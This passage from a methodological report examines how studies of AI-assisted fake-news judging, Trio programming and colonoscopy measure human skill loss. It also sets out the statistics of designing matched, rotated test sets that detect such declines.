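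The items that people judged at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill loss, because people had not just been using the chatbot. On those items, accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a confidence interval from a 15-point fall to a 2-point rise. Rani and colleagues therefore attribute the larger fall at the end of the session at least partly to short-term dependence or fatigue. But each fall has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the 8.5-point gap between them could be due to chance.

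The study also had no group that took the same tests without ever using the chatbot, as the researchers acknowledge. People might have done worse in week 4 simply because they were tired of the task.

### How the choice of news items affected the result

Rani and colleagues drew 55 items at random from a collection of 12,500. Their chatbot misjudged six, so they used only the other 49. This kept the chatbot from arguing for wrong answers, but it also changed what the study measured.

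With all 55 items, the chatbot would have been right 89% of the time, so dropping the six probably made its help look more useful than it would be in practice. It also meant that agreeing with the chatbot was always a good strategy. Participants who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and they expressed agreement more often as the weeks passed. Occasional chatbot errors might have kept them more alert. In Reichenbach and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, students who saw an early wrong diagnosis kept checking the readings more thoroughly.

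The six missing items are also the ones where people would most need their own judgement, because the AI would have misled them. The study can't show whether people became worse at judging items like these.

Each test had only four new items, too few to measure any one person's decline. Participants saw two fakes at the end of each session, so they could catch only 0%, 50% or 100% of them. About a quarter of the participants came to feel that the AI was teaching them to spot fakes, even as their performance declined, according to MIT News. But the 15.3-point fall is an average for all 67 people, and the tests can't show which of them got worse.

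The most serious doubt is whether the fakes were equally hard each week. Rani and colleagues describe the items as randomly selected but don't report balancing their difficulty. How much this matters depends on whether each participant got a separate random selection, and their description leaves that unclear. Suppose the detection rates of individual fakes vary with a standard deviation of 20 points:

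- If everyone saw the same two fakes in a given test, the average difficulty of two tests would typically differ by about 20 points.
- If each of the 67 people got their own random selection, the difference would typically be only about 2 points.

In the first case, harder fakes in week 4 could explain both the whole decline and the stable accuracy on real items. The researchers' statistical model adjusts for differences between people but not between items, so it doesn't rule this out.

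Even if people did become worse at spotting fake news, they might not have become worse at finding errors in an AI assistant's own work. The fake news items contained clues that a summary with one wrong percentage lacks. They combined an AI-generated picture with a made-up headline, so a reader could identify a fake by an odd shadow in the picture. A reader could also reject one fake caption for its tone alone, because it described the World Economic Forum as a meeting about further exploiting the world's financial systems.

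Participants in this study used the chatbot to check material from elsewhere, but people checking what an assistant wrote have to doubt the assistant. Participants also knew that their task was to tell real items from fake ones, whereas someone reading a summary at work usually wants to use it. Checking outside material and checking an assistant's writing both involve judging whether a claim is plausible, so some of the skill may carry over. To find out how much, researchers would have to test the same people on both.

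### Bugs in a quiz on a new library

Shen and Tamkin studied learning rather than skill loss, using Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Their quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15 percentage points. This is slightly less than the gap between the averages Anthropic reports.

The debugging questions covered mistakes that are typical of this kind of programming. One showed code that incorrectly started a *nursery*, the part of a Trio program that starts tasks and waits for them to finish. The questions also covered a missing `await`. For example, a program that should pause for two seconds before printing "Hello World" will print it immediately if the programmer writes `trio.sleep(2)` instead of `await trio.sleep(2)`.

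The choice of bugs may help explain why the gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions. Python normally displays a warning when a program skips an `await`, and people without AI ran into more warnings and errors of this kind while coding. The median participant without AI encountered three errors of any kind, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned to debug by resolving these errors themselves. The quiz therefore tested some mistakes that one group had just practised fixing. It can't show whether that group would have been better at finding a silent defect that neither group had encountered.

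People answering debugging questions also know to look for a fault. The questions test whether someone can find and explain the fault, which is only part of the skill a reviewer needs when nothing indicates that the code is wrong.

We also can't conclude that AI harms debugging more than it harms code reading, where the gap was smallest. The researchers did not plan this comparison, and the formula above shows that questions of medium difficulty produce a larger gap than very easy or very hard ones for the same underlying difference in skill.

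The researchers took care over the difficulty of the quiz as a whole. They tried five versions and used item response theory to check that each question had a suitable average score and was related to the total score. In one pilot, they saw people scrolling between questions to work out the answers, so they put related questions on separate pages.

In an earlier pilot, about 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, roughly a quarter did so despite stricter instructions. The researchers then changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check for AI use. In a study of skill loss, secret AI use could hide the loss completely, because the people who had come to rely on AI most might also be the most tempted to use it in the test.

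### Polyps as natural test items

The Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues used natural targets, the adenomas that patients already had. Sánchez reports that doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of the 648 they performed without AI in the three months afterwards. The confidence interval for the fall in the detection rate runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for other factors.

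Natural targets make the test realistic, but researchers can't keep them the same from one test to the next, and the earlier and later patients in the study differed. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, critics also objected that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Without that information, we can't tell whether the doctors had become less skilled or had just spent less time looking. An earlier trial had found no benefit from the same type of AI assistance, which makes it harder to argue that doctors had come to depend on it.

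In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no significant loss of skill. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. They counted how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
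|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement between the first and last phases is mostly due to a change in who did the work. Three of the doctors with lower rates together performed 299 colonoscopies in the first phase but only 56 in the last. If each doctor had done the same share of the work as in the first phase, the group's final rate would have been about 30%. The share of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found far fewer polyps, also fell from 26% to 15%.

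The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors no longer have AI.

The two studies also counted different targets. Larger polyps are presumably easier to see, so a test that excludes those under 5 mm could miss a decline in finding small ones. The Norwegian doctors estimated polyp size themselves, so a doctor who judged a 4 mm polyp to be 5 mm would have raised their own score.

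The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a moderate loss either, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

### How precisely one test measures sensitivity

Planted errors let researchers control the difficulty, but even a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean items measures d′ only roughly. Gan and Gan give a standard error of 0.25 for such a test, assuming that people catch 50% of the errors and wrongly report 5% of the clean items.

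About three-quarters of the uncertainty in this example comes from the clean items. Two more false alarms would change d′ by about 0.2, compared with only 0.05 for two more catches. Using 400 clean items instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16. When false alarms are rare, researchers who can add only one kind of item should therefore add clean ones.

Even a 200-item test measures change poorly, because d′ would have to fall by about 0.7 between two such tests for the drop to be statistically significant. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, detection would have to drop from 50% to about 25%. With 400 clean items in each test, it would still have to drop to about 32%. Detection of the medium errors in the earlier table fell from 50.0% to 37.8%, a drop that neither test could reliably distinguish from chance variation.

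Gan and Gan consider even smaller losses. In their illustration, one period without enough practice would lower detection from 50% to about 45%. To have an 80% chance of finding that drop, a researcher would need about 70 people to take both 200-item tests, and more if some people lost much more skill than others. If each item took five minutes to check, each test would take nearly 17 hours.

Researchers will usually have to give each person fewer items and combine the results of many people. They can then estimate the group's average loss but can't tell which individuals lost skill.

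### Matched sets of items, rotated between groups

Studies that test people twice to measure skill loss should use *matched sets* of items. If both tests use the same items, some people will remember the answers, and if the second test uses new items that aren't matched, it may be harder or easier than the first. Matched sets contain different items, but they have the same number of items without errors and the same number of errors of each kind and level of subtlety, as measured in a pilot. The sets should also be similar in topic, length and format.

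No two sets will match perfectly, so researchers should also randomly divide participants into two groups. One group takes set A first and set B a year later, and the other takes them in the opposite order.

Suppose people initially catch 60% of the errors in set A and 50% of those in set B, and that a year of relying on AI lowers both rates by five points:

| | First test | Second test | Change |
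|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Set A: 60% | Set B: 45% | −15 points |
| Group 2 | Set B: 50% | Set A: 55% | +5 points |
| Average | 55% | 50% | −5 points |

If everyone had taken the sets in the first group's order, the loss would have looked three times its actual size. In the second group's order, people would have seemed to improve. Averaging the two groups gives the correct loss because each set appears equally often on both dates. For three tests, researchers can use three sets and three groups in a Latin square, as Nahar and colleagues did with true answers and fabrications.

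Two sets of errors with the same average detection rate can be affected differently by the same loss of skill. Under the earlier formula, the detection rate for ten medium errors falls from 50% to 37.8%, while the rate for five very easy and five very hard errors falls only from 50% to 47.7%. Researchers therefore need to match the individual errors in the two sets, not just the averages.

The groups also have to stay comparable. Of the 105 people who began the fake-news study, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. If people who started with the harder set were more likely to quit, the two orders would no longer be balanced. Colleagues may also discuss the items, so a company testing its staff may want to keep one set in reserve.

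Rotating the test items doesn't show whether AI caused a decline, since everyone may have become bored with the tests or busier at work. Gan and Gan propose introducing the AI tool to teams in random order, so that on any test date some teams have used it for longer than others and some haven't started. If all the teams decline equally, the tool probably isn't the cause. They also suggest giving some randomly chosen teams training to replace the lost practice, to test whether that loss explains a decline among the tool's users.
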